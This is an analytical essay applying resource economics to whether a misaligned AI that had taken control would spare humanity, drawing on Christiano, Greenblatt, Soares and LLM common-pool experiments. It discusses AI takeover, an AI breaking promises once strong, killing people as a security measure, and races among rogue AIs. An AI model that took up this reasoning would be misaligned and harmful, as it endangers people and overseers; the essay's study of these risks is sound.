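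*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, considers a young AI that people could still shut down but allow to grow in return for a share of the universe. It argues that an indifferent AI would probably not value keeping its word for its own sake, so it would break the promise once it was strong enough. Trade on credit avoids this problem because the AI pays first, but it works only for things that people have yet to produce and that the AI still wants from them. A comment on *AI rights for human safety* by one of its authors suggests that how long such a trading relationship lasts depends on whether people retain an advantage in producing anything.

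### Would the AI create a rival?

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) offers a different reason for restraint. An AI might be afraid to create the means of taking everything. Gans starts with what economists call a jungle economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In such an economy, an AI that is stronger than every person and can always use more resources ends up with all of them.

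The AI has to become that strong first. Gans ranks people from weakest to strongest and assumes that the AI can spend resources to overtake more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people own 100 units in total, spread evenly, and that overtaking a fraction *y* of them takes 60*y*² units. The AI stops at about 83% of people, because overtaking anyone stronger would take more than they own. If it took 40*y*² units instead, the AI would overtake everyone. Strong people can therefore be safe when gaining power takes many resources, but more efficient methods would remove that protection.

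Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs that specialize in particular tasks, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. A paperclip AI that created such a specialist would face the same problem that people face with the paperclip AI. The new AI would be stronger, would have a different goal and could take all the paperclip AI's resources. An intelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and never create one. It would still create specialists in research, which would not be strong enough to take its resources. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would remain weak and get its resources through voluntary trade, so people would be no worse off.

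Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could design the specialist to hand over everything it gained. The specialist could never be certain that it had gained enough power or that nobody would need it again, so it might keep using resources to make itself stronger.

Gans acknowledges that his conclusion fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. It would then not need a specialist, and the paperclip catastrophe would again be possible. Copying could have the same effect, because conflict arises in his model only if the new AI has different interests, and an exact copy might share the original's goal. Thompson, who cites Gans, sets the problem aside by assuming an AI strong enough to control any others it creates.

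## If sparing people costs so little, is there a reason to do it?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI that had no further use for human labour would leave people alive, but several on both sides agree that it would give up very little by sparing them.

In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought most of the gain would come from speed. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill a great many people, and he guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by "more like a month than a year". He considered the energy it could get by burning the biosphere negligible by comparison.

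Ryan Greenblatt reached similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, at a cost of well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. The cost depends on what the AI preserves:

- Protecting the Earth's environment costs the most, though probably still less than a billionth.
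- Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruins the environment costs less.
- Keeping only uploads, which are digital copies of people's brains that a computer can run, might cost about a trillionth.

Ord's figures for how much of the reachable universe is lost to delay provide a check on these numbers. They imply that a month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion. At that rate, Christiano's range corresponds to delays of between two days and five and a half years. Neither he nor Greenblatt derived the month from a model of industrial growth, and it could easily be wrong, but the true delay would have to be more than 60 times longer before the loss exceeded a billionth.

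Leaving the Earth its sunlight would take even less from the AI, about half a billionth of the Sun's output. By comparison, if the AI could reach four billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a month's delay would lose it the equivalent of about six billion stars.

An AI gives up this little by sparing people only if it is both patient and secure. If its industry doubles every year, an AI that starts a month late has about 6% less at any given date during the growth phase, which would matter a great deal if it only cared about the next ten years. Greenblatt makes a similar exception for AIs that would lose much more than a millionth of what they value by waiting a month. Even a perfectly patient AI could lose that much. If it faced a 1% yearly risk of shutdown until its expansion was under way, another month of exposure would reduce what it could expect to achieve by about one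 part in 1,200.

### A small cost is still a cost

Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire who had about $170 billion. The Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he would need a reason to do it. Similarly, an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would need a reason to leave a gap for the Earth.

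Yudkowsky adds that even a billionaire who gave away $77 at random until his money ran out would probably never fund your particular cause. Arnault could make about two billion such gifts, and there are far more than two billion things to spend $77 on. Similarly, an AI could spare the resources to leave the Earth alone, but it could also spare them for any number of other things that need as little and do nothing for its goal.

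Yudkowsky's analogy refutes the one argument he aimed it at, that superintelligent AIs would leave people alone simply because the solar system is large. An optimizer indifferent to people gains nothing by sparing them, so it would not give up even a small amount of resources to do so.

Christiano does not dispute this, but he argues that when sparing people takes so few resources, even a very weak motive can change the outcome. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals they will never see, or on honouring gods that most of them do not believe in. So he thinks we have to ask whether an AI would care about people even slightly, for or against them, to predict what it would do.

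Greenblatt similarly expects that everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion, if AIs held all the power, did not care about people and had no outside incentive to protect them. Soares replied to Christiano that his own essay was only about an AI that is "utterly indifferent". He thought it moderately likely that a real AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans.

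They therefore agree about the resources needed to spare people and about what a purely indifferent AI would do, but disagree about how likely an AI is to have a motive to spare them. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. One reader of his post, who accepted the reasoning about resources, could not put it above 10 to 15%.

A small motive to spare people can also be either a fixed share of the AI's resources or a fixed amount. Suppose the AI reserves a billionth of its resources for people's welfare, however much it has. That is 66 times what it would lose by delaying for a month. Suppose instead that it values people's survival as much as one solar system full of paperclips. If its goal is linear in resources, this second motive is far too weak, though it may sound stronger, because a month's delay would lose it billions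 of solar systems. Christiano's and Greenblatt's argument works for motives of the first kind.

Even then, the AI might fail to act. Greenblatt notes that people and organizations rarely pursue extremely minor aims well when those aims are unrelated to their main work, because getting around to them takes effort. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at this, and considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

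### Option value

Resource economics suggests that even an indifferent AI might leave something alone because it does not yet know what the thing is worth and could never get it back. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by the economist Claude Henry the same year showed that a landowner in this position should be slower to develop the land than a standard comparison of expected costs and benefits implies.

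The OECD defines the extra benefit, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information an owner gains by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the owner is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and the owner can learn more by waiting. In this report's terms, an AI that leaves a forest standing for this reason is keeping it rather than sparing it, because the forest might turn out to be valuable to the AI.

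Suppose, with invented numbers, that the paperclip AI would gain 10 units of resources by clearing a forest, whether it does so this year or next. There is a 5% chance that something in the forest, such as an unusual enzyme, will be worth 200 units to its industry if the forest is still there. Otherwise the standing forest is worth nothing. The AI will know by next year which is the case.

On average, the standing forest is worth 5% of 200, which is 10 units, the same as clearing it. An AI that ignored what it was going to learn would therefore see no benefit in waiting, and would clear the forest now rather than get the same 10 units a year later. But if it waits, it can keep the forest in the 5% of cases where it turns out to be valuable and clear it in the other 95%. Next year, this will be worth

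0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5 units on average.

The extra 9.5 units, discounted to the present, are the option value. In general, with *δ* as the discount factor, it is

*δ* × (average of the better choice in each case − the better of the two averages).

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that this can never be negative, since an owner who learns something can always ignore it. He also notes that it does not depend on risk aversion, the preference for a certain amount over a gamble with the same average. An AI that values every paperclip equally has no such preference, but it would still be better off waiting in the example, provided its rate of return was not too high.

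At a return of 5%, waiting is worth 18.6 units today, compared with 10 for clearing the forest immediately. The two options are worth the same at a return of 95%. An AI whose resources doubled every year, a return of 100%, would therefore clear the forest immediately, but by a small margin. If learning took two years instead of one, an AI would clear it immediately at any return above about 40%.

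Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example of a project that looks profitable from the start. Developing an ecosystem costs 1 unit and later yields either 4 units or nothing, with equal chances, so the expected profit is 1. An owner who waits one period learns the outcome in advance and develops only if the project will succeed. Waiting then yields a profit of 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, one period later. The owner should wait if 1.5*δ* is greater than 1, which requires a *δ* above two thirds or, equivalently, a return below 50%.

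Option value therefore protects things least in the growth phase, when an AI has the most reason to clear them. Once returns fall close to zero, the AI would lose almost nothing by waiting until it had learned all it could from what remained, but many useful things to study could be gone by then.

Later research identified other limits. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the case for delaying irreversible investments holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails for owners who are very reluctant to shift benefits from one date to another. A patient AI with a linear goal does not have this reluctance. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) matters more for an AI. It shows that some of the standard conclusions change when an owner can develop part of a resource rather than all or none of it. An AI that wants to find out if a forest contains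 a useful enzyme might need only a few hectares of it.

### What people might be worth as a source of information

The same reasoning could apply to people. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that people might be useful to an AI for science, or for dealing with other powerful beings. For instance, an AI that expected to meet alien civilizations might learn something about them by studying human civilization, the only one available to it.

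A patient and secure AI would have reason to accept a month's delay if it expected people to add just one part in 66 billion to everything it eventually achieved. A one-in-a-million chance of learning something that improved the total by 0.0015% would be enough. Knowledge that helped every factory would also keep its value through the growth phase.

It is much harder to argue that this would protect everyone. The economist Martin Weitzman studied which living things to preserve when the aim is to preserve diversity. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, considers a conservationist with a limited budget and ranks each species by

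(*D* + *U*) × Δ*P*/*C*.

*D* is how distinctive the species is, *U* is its direct benefit, Δ*P* is how much protection would raise its chance of survival, and *C* is the cost of protecting it. For an indifferent AI, *U* would include only useful services.

Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains the model by comparing species to libraries. Each library has some books of its own and some that other libraries also hold. Suppose one library has a 99% chance of surviving and another has 1%, and you can raise either chance by one percentage point for the same cost. Weitzman's answer is to make the first library completely safe, though many people would help the endangered one.

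For example, suppose each library has 100 books of its own, and both have copies of another 100. Helping either library saves one of its own books on average. Making the first library safe also guarantees that the shared books survive, which saves another 0.99 of a book on average. Helping the second saves only 0.01 of a shared book on average, because the shared books will almost certainly survive in the first.

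Weitzman proved that a conservationist always does best by spending the entire budget on a favoured group of species and leaving the others with minimal protection. In *What to Preserve?* (1993), an earlier study of cranes, he also discounted future diversity to its present value, so a high discount rate would lower the value of keeping a species for the distant future.

People are similar enough that a few thousand would carry most of humanity's common genetic variation. Their memories and skills differ more, but an AI could learn much of what millions of bakers or electricians know by studying a few hundred. Once it had enough people to study, each additional person would have a very low *D*. An AI could therefore preserve humanity for its diversity and still let nearly everyone now alive die.

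### Would a record do as well?

The AI might not need to keep even a few thousand people if it could record what it wanted to know. In a discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay predicting that AI will leave humanity alive but powerless, one participant said a sufficiently stingy AI could store human genetic data and the contents of the internet, then restart humanity when that was more convenient. AIs pretending to be human would raise the first generation. The participant acknowledged that everyone now alive would die.

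Unlike waiting, recording lets the AI clear the site at once and still benefit from what it learns later. Suppose that, in the forest example, the AI can use 1 unit of resources to scan the forest and store samples, and that this record preserves nine tenths of whatever the forest would have been worth. The average value of each choice today is then as follows.

| Rate of return | Clear now | Wait a year, then decide | Record, then clear now |
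|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 18.6 | 17.6 |
| 70% | 10 | 11.5 | 14.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 9.75 | 13.5 |

If the return is above about 17%, the AI does better to record the forest and clear it, but at a low return it keeps the forest because the record is imperfect. Recording is therefore most attractive in the growth phase, when returns are high but the AI's recording methods are likely to be at their worst.

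A record might miss a lot, because the AI has to decide what to measure when it makes one. If the forest is still alive, the AI can go back and study it to answer questions that nobody has thought of yet. Frozen seeds preserve genes but not the way thousands of species interact. Everything a person has written does not show how they would respond to something new. These are good reasons to preserve the original while records are crude. They become weaker as the AI learns to scan in more detail, and would disappear if it could reconstruct a forest or a mind from a scan whenever it had a question.

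Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether a person would survive being scanned. One said that a reconstruction with similar memories would be more like a twin than a continuation of the same person. The answer does not affect the prediction, since an indifferent AI would only care whether the copy provided the same information. Greenblatt counts a scan as death if the person would object to it on reflection.

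### Slight concern and distant trading partners

The other reasons come mostly from outside resource economics. An AI might care slightly about people for their own sake, in which case it would not be indifferent in the sense used here. Christiano argues that minds tend to acquire their preferences in messy ways, and that an AI could come to care a little about the civilization that created it in many ways. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might be enough to make an AI care this much. Most people would not want to let an intelligent octopus civilization die out if they could save it safely using a trivial amount of resources, and an AI might pick up a similar attitude.

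Soares doubts that such a preference would be for people as they are. He points out that humans who decided to preserve nature might also want to change it, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, an AI that liked something about humans might replace them with an improved version. The objection is serious because if a slight preference is enough to make an AI keep people, a slight preference for something else could make it replace them.

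An indifferent AI might also preserve people because somebody else would reward it for doing so. If it later met aliens who cared about the species it had displaced, they might offer it resources in return for living humans. Some researchers think such a trade could work without any contact, an idea known as acausal trade, in which each side predicts what the other would do and acts accordingly. Christiano gives the example of people who survive elsewhere and run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity. The people would reward the AIs that behaved kindly, so a real AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation might behave kindly just in case.

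Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell stored brain scans to aliens, but doesn't think this should reassure anyone. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's estimate added that the aliens would have to care about humans in particular, rather than being just as happy with a trillion other beings. If the aliens would accept scans, the AI would have little reason to keep people alive. Nobody has evidence about what aliens want, so any probability here is largely a guess.

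### People as a security risk

Leaving people alone could also be dangerous for the AI. Soares points out that a civilization that has just built one superintelligent AI might build another, which could threaten the first even if people themselves didn't. He thinks it would be easier for the first AI to kill everyone than to secure all its infrastructure against whatever they might build, or to monitor clever people who were trying to avoid detection.

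The risk that people could later take the AI's resources is a reason to kill them even if their bodies and land are worthless, and it could easily outweigh the loss from delay. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that the people it spared would one day deprive it of everything, the AI's expected loss would be a billionth of its eventual resources, which is 66 times what it would lose by waiting a month.

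The AI could not bring back people it had killed, but it also might not be able to recover from being overthrown. Option value is therefore a reason to preserve people only if the AI expects the value of what it learns from them to exceed the risk of keeping them.

In the same discussion, another commenter replied that policing would take few resources, because several superintelligent AIs could guard each person without using much more energy than the person does. The guards could also run the shelters and other facilities people lived in, and they would be copies of security systems the AI would need elsewhere anyway. Christiano likewise thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

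Protecting the AI from people would take very little of the Sun's output. If the guards for each person used ten times as much power as a human body, protecting the AI from 8 billion people would take 8 trillion watts, or about two parts in 100 trillion of that output.

It is less clear how safe this would make the AI. To reduce the expected loss to that of a month's delay, the guards would have to keep the total risk below one in 66 billion for as long as people existed. No one knows how to show that a security system is that reliable. But an AI that could not do this would also face risks from accidents, errors in copying its goals and rebellions among its own machines. Killing everyone would not remove those risks, so what matters is how much risk people would add to them.

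The answer probably changes over time. An AI that had just taken control might have few robots to guard many hostile people. Trying to kill everyone could also go wrong, and could kill workers the AI still needed. Later, when it had surrounded the Sun with collectors, people without their own computers or factories would have very little chance of building a rival. So policing would be least reliable in the early years, when high returns already gave the AI the most reason to take people's land.

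Sparing people would take so few resources that even tiny considerations can decide whether an AI does it. A patient AI would weigh a slight chance of learning something useful from people against a slight chance that they would cause trouble, and either could matter thousands of times more than what the AI would lose by delaying. Resource economics provides a way to compare the two but no estimate of either.

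### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt nevertheless estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people would die on average across the possible cases, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. The estimate combines three causes of death. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
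| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people on average |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Taking and holding power | 5% | About 25% of people on average |

(The figures for taking and holding power assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.)

The 15% estimate for industrial expansion depends mainly on the AIs' motives. Greenblatt multiplies an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small reason to keep people alive by an 80% chance that a small reason is enough, which gives about 70%. He raises this a little because the AIs might care about people more than slightly or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including the 15% chance that it kills everyone.

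These numbers therefore do not describe an indifferent optimizer. Greenblatt expects industrial expansion to kill everyone if the AI lacks the small reason to spare them. Replacing his 85% with the sceptical reader's 10 to 15%, while keeping the 80%, would lower the chance that a small reason protects people from about 70% to about 10%.

One critic argued in 2026 that Greenblatt gave too much weight to outcomes in which a large share of people die but many survive. The critic put the overall chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people at 8%, the chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions at 29%, and the chance of few or no deaths at 63%. The critic expected an AI takeover to kill about 89% of people on average.

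The critic mainly argued that people would fight back desperately if industry began to make the Earth uninhabitable, and that the AI would then either lose or decide to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies can also keep most people alive, but once these are overwhelmed, deaths rise very quickly. The critic added that a takeover might not be the work of a rational AI, since today's systems often defy people after lapsing into a delusional or malicious persona.

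The argument about resistance is persuasive for an AI that people could still hurt. It is weaker for an AI with effective control, which would not need to fear people and could move them into shelters before the environment collapsed if it had any reason to keep them. The argument about irrational AI is a reason to doubt all predictions based on the holding rule, including those in which people survive.

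## What changes when several optimizers compete?

Most of the analysis so far assumes a single AI that controls every asset. If it leaves a forest standing this year, the forest will still be there next year. Suppose instead that several AIs are each strong enough to take the forest, and none can keep the others out. If one AI waits, a rival may fell the trees first.

### Open access

Economists call a resource open access if nobody can exclude anyone else from using it. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that overfishing happens because the fish in the sea yield no economic rent, the profit left after paying the costs of catching them. While fishing is profitable, more boats arrive, until the catch is worth only what it costs to bring in.

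In the earlier example, where each unit of fish was worth 1 and cost 10/*x* to catch from a stock of *x*, a sole owner with a discount rate of zero would keep 55 units in the sea and make a profit of about 1 unit a year. Under open access, boats keep coming until only 10 units are left and nobody makes a profit. A sole owner would fish the stock down that far only if its discount rate were infinite. Under open access, this happens even if every boat owner is perfectly patient, because any fish one owner leaves in the sea can be caught by another.

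Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" made the problem famous. Karpoff (2021) criticizes Hardin for blaming free will in a crowded world, and contrasts this explanation with older work on property rights, including Gordon's. For AIs, the contrast is a reason to consider what each one can claim and defend, as well as how much it wants.

### Two patient users of one stock

Suppose that two AIs share a fish stock with a capacity of 100 units and a growth rate of 5%, that fishing costs nothing, and that the rate of return elsewhere is zero. A sole owner would keep 50 units and catch 1.25 a year forever.

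If one of the two AIs leaves an extra unit in the sea, it will grow to at most 1.05 units by next year. If both AIs then catch as much as they can, the first AI will get half of that, or about 0.53, so it does better to catch the unit today. The other AI faces the same choice, so together they empty the sea. Leaving the unit would be worthwhile only if it doubled within a year, so having one rival here raises the return needed to justify waiting to 100% a year.

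Patience can still help if the AIs agree to a truce. Each takes half of the yearly growth *F*(*x*), and if either takes more, the other stops holding back. An AI that breaks the truce gets the whole stock *x* at once but loses its half of the growth in every later year, which is worth *F*(*x*)/2*r* at a rate of return *r*. The truce therefore holds only while

*F*(*x*)/2*r* ≥ *x*.

For this stock, *x* can be at most 100 × (1 − 2*r*/0.05).

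| Rate of return | Sole owner's stock | Best stock under a truce | Stock after a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2% | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 3% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two users sharing the stock can keep some fish alive at rates of return below 2.5%, half the sole owner's limit. With ten users, the limit is 0.5%. A truce also requires each AI to notice quickly when another cheats, and it fails if the cheater can destroy its rivals with the resources it seizes. During the growth phase, when returns might be 69% a year or more, no truce could save this stock, and a sole owner would not keep it either.

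Competition does less damage if no user can take everything at once. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) calculates how four self-interested users would treat a shared energy reserve that regrows. Each could draw no more than it needed in that round. Even when their combined needs exceeded what the reserve could regrow, the users preserved it if they gave the next round 95% as much weight as the present one, but drained it at 90%.

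### Why a race removes restraint

A rival also changes the holding rule. Suppose there is a chance *k* each year that another AI will seize an asset before its present owner can dismantle it. An owner that waits a year then expects to recover only (1 − *k*)*M* of the material value, so it should keep the asset while

*y* − *m* ≥ (*r* + *k*)*M* + *g*.

At a 5% return, the AI in the first example kept a power line with net services of 7, a material value of 20 and a site value of 1. With a rival nearby, it would scrap the line if *k* were above 25%. Assets with little scrap value are less likely to be looted. An AI gains nothing by stripping a mine shaft before its rival does, although the two might fight over who uses it.

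For people, the most important open-access resource may be the Earth's ability to lose heat. An AI that builds another fusion plant gets all of the plant's power but suffers only part of the harm from the warming. In Thompson's model, competition helped people because they could move their production to a rival AI that took less, but moving would not protect them if the whole planet overheated.

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that conflict among AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If all the AIs delayed expanding by a few days, together they would end up with almost exactly the same resources. But an AI that expanded a few days before the others might get a much larger share, and it might have to take resources from people to win a war. He thinks people are less likely to die simply because an AI wanted their resources and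 did not care about them.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose two equally strong AIs are expanding and one pauses for 30 days to keep the Earth livable. Assume, for illustration, that they eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to the size of their industries when the growth phase ends.

| Time for industry to double | Share of the AI that paused |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 49% |
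| 4 months | 46% |
| 1 month | 33% |
| 10 days | 11% |

By Ord's figures, a month's delay for everyone would lose only about one part in 66 billion. But even with yearly doubling, the AI that paused alone would lose about 3%. If it had reserved a billionth of its resources for people's welfare, that loss would be about 30 million times the reserve. Shares might also not be proportional. If a slight lead were enough to win a war, the AI that paused could lose everything.

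In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt similarly says that a small motive to keep people alive would not be enough if several AIs were in an industrial race they could not coordinate to stop, and if sparing people would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. The industrial expansion could go ahead even if only some of the AIs wanted it, unless they all reached an agreement or the others fought to stop it. He also thinks that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that one would benefit from killing huge numbers of people, for example with a pandemic.

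Soares replied to Christiano that he did not particularly expect long fights over resources. He thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage, which would keep any conflict short. If he is right, the single-owner analysis would soon apply, though even a short race could do irreversible damage. They disagree about how fast one AI could pull ahead, and neither offers a model of that.

If the two AIs in the example agreed to pause for the same month, neither would fall behind. An AI that cared slightly about people could even compensate an indifferent rival for pausing, since the rival would need very little. But each would gain by secretly continuing to build, so the agreement would work only if they could inspect each other's industry and punish cheating.

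Enforceable claims to territory would also help, because an AI that was certain of keeping its forest could set *k* to zero and return to the original holding rule. Such claims would protect the AI's assets from its rivals, but they would not protect the people living there from the AI unless those people also had claims that somebody enforced.

### A race into space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what happens when nobody can enforce property rights to unsettled stars. Colonists send "seeds" to the resources around a star, build a colony there, and then launch new seeds toward more distant stars. The colonists may want different things, but eventually the only ones near the frontier will be those whose strategies sustained the highest average speed, because the others will have fallen behind.

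Imagine two groups whose seeds travel at half the speed of light between stars 10 light years apart, so each trip takes 20 years. One group spends 10 years at each star before launching again, and the other spends 100 years building something it values. The first group averages a third of the speed of light and the second a twelfth. After 1,200 years, the first has reached 400 light years from home and the second 100, so the first could hold 64 times the volume of territory.

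The frontier colonists might use up whatever they found in order to launch sooner, even if few of the original settlers had wanted to live that way. More generally, Hanson (2008) argues that some of our descendants might be inclined to strip their surroundings as fast as possible, while others might prefer to disturb them very little. Which kind becomes common depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

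Hanson's 1998 model is about the frontier, but the Earth would be at the centre. The race could still affect the Earth, because the AIs would need energy and materials to launch their first probes. If two AIs launched equally fast probes and each star went to whoever arrived first, a month's lead would win every star. Over a billion light years, however, a probe could make up a month's delay by being about one part in 12 billion faster. An AI might therefore do better to improve its probes than to launch them first, provided its rival could not stop it from launching later.

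A patient AI that valued forests could also expand as fast as the others and plant forests behind the frontier once doing so was safe. But it would still have lost the forests it used up on Earth. A race, like a high rate of return, most endangers the things an AI wants but cannot rebuild.

### If property is secure

Secure property changes the competition, because owners have to buy what they want. Frank Ramsey, who devised the formula relating ρ to *r*, suggested in 1928 that if people differed in patience, the thrifty would eventually own everything and the rest would live at subsistence.

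The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, households have different rates of pure time preference and cannot borrow against their future wages. In the long-run steady state, the rate of return equals the most patient household's rate of time preference. That return is too low for the other households to hold on to their capital, so they gradually spend it. The most patient household ends up with all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

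An AI could pull ahead of people well before the economy reached a steady state. Suppose that people and a patient AI each start with half of the world's capital, and that capital returns 0.69 a year. The AI's goal is linear in resources, so it reinvests everything. People have a ρ of 0.02 and an *η* of 1.35, the average estimate in the survey Binder reports. If they live on the income from their capital, Ramsey's formula gives a growth rate for their wealth of (0.69 − 0.02)/1.35, or about 0.50 a year. After ten years, they are over 140 times as rich as before but own about an eighth of the total. After thirty years, they own about 0.3%.

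Impatience explains little of this gap. Even if people were perfectly patient (ρ = 0), their wealth would grow at only about 0.51 a year, because they have less use for extra wealth as they get richer. Impatience matters more once growth stops. If *r* fell close to zero, people with their original preferences would halve their remaining capital about every 47 years.

Under these conditions, power grids and factories survive as property because no one has to strip them before a rival can, and a buyer pays for the services they will provide. The new owner then applies the ordinary holding rule. The sale changes who receives the income and who decides what happens next. People who enjoy a forest can keep it as long as they own it, but if they sell it to an indifferent AI, the AI will keep it only if the forest is worth more to it than other uses of the land and timber.

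People could slow this process by putting capital in permanent trusts whose managers may not spend it or sell the land. Governments could also tax capital and distribute the revenue. Becker's model assumes that people can still earn wages, but those wages might not be enough to live on if Barnett is right about how AI affects pay. The model also assumes that owners obey the law. An AI with effective control would obey it only if that served its goal, so the model fits best if several AIs hold each other to the rules or people are still strong enough to enforce them.

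The two kinds of competition therefore favour different owners. Open access rewards whoever takes resources fastest, and secure property rewards whoever reinvests the most.

### Experiments with language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiments on how groups of language models manage a shared stock, using a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it never recovers. The group can sustain a monthly catch of 10 tonnes each, and it succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months. In two other versions, the shared resource is grass for sheep or clean water in a river.

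GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen models, succeeded in 53.3% of runs, and most of the weaker ones used up the stock in the first month or two. Poor foresight seems to explain many of the failures, since models that could work out a sustainable catch lasted longer. Telling each agent how much would be too much if everyone took it raised average survival by four months. Groups that could not talk overused the resource by 22% more than groups that could.

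Piatti and colleagues then added a newcomer to groups of four that had been fishing together for three months. They told the newcomer to maximize its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare, so it is the agent in these experiments most like an indifferent optimizer. The success rate fell to 33.3%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Several follow-ups in 2026 used newer models.

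| Experiment | Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues, GPT-4o | Five equal users | 53.3% |
| | Greedy newcomer | 33.3% |
| Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, GPT-5 | Four equal users | 100% |
| | One user may take everything left | 0% |
| Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, eight models | Plentiful fish, no laws | 52.5% |
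| | Plentiful fish, binding laws | 75% |
| | Too few fish for everyone, binding laws | 2.5% |
| Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, Qwen3-32B | One user trained on documents about helpful people | 14 of 15 |
| | One user trained on documents about exploitative people | 0 of 15 |

(In Rehm's experiment, a run succeeded only if the stock lasted and nobody starved.)

Borah shows that the outcome depends heavily on how much each user can take. In one version, three agents choose first and a "king" can then take up to all of what remains. GPT-5 groups, which had always succeeded with four equal users, never lasted the full 12 rounds with a king. The models tested chose the more profitable long-term strategy at least 92% of the time when Borah asked them directly, so ignorance doesn't explain all the failures. In successful runs shown for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little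 until the last round and then took a large share, as a patient owner would if it knew when the game ended.

The equal users' success is less impressive than it looks. Besides its catch, each agent in this game received a quarter of whatever the group left in the pool. An agent gained 1 point by taking a unit and 0.75 points by leaving it, so restraint meant giving up only 0.25 points per unit, even before the agents considered the future.

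Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave agents a stronger reason to take too much. Four copies of a small recent model from OpenAI, Google or xAI shared the energy reserve described earlier. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running and did not let them communicate. When the reserve could meet demand, the agents preserved it. When demand was 20% above the reserve's maximum replenishment rate, they almost completely emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. Calculations showed that self-interested users who gave enough weight to the future would have preserved it even then. Asking the models to reason for longer greatly reduced the damage for Google's model but did not help the other two.

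Better institutions sometimes helped. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents elected leaders who proposed fishing policies, and groups survived more than twice as long. Rehm had agents write and vote on laws that the simulation enforced. When fish were plentiful, the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. When there were too few fish for everyone, agents often drafted laws to expel a member but voted them down. Giving agents a reserve to share out at the start raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%.

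These results are very weak evidence of how a future optimizer with a settled goal would behave. The models' choices varied with wording that would not matter to such an AI. In Rehm's experiment, one sentence of framing could raise agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Kumar and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by training it on documents about why people use AI, without changing the rules of the game. A capable optimizer would also be less likely to destroy a stock by miscalculating, but it might destroy one on purpose if the return elsewhere was high enough.

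The experiments closest to the theory are those of Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, who told six models to maximize their own points. They used one-off games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. The five newer models nearly always defected. The researchers then measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved under different rules:

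- Binding contracts, in which players agree to pay each other depending on what they do, achieved 80%.
- A mediator, to whom players could hand over their decisions, achieved 70%.
- Playing repeatedly with the same partner achieved 59%.
- Playing with changing partners whose past behaviour was visible achieved 23 to 32%.

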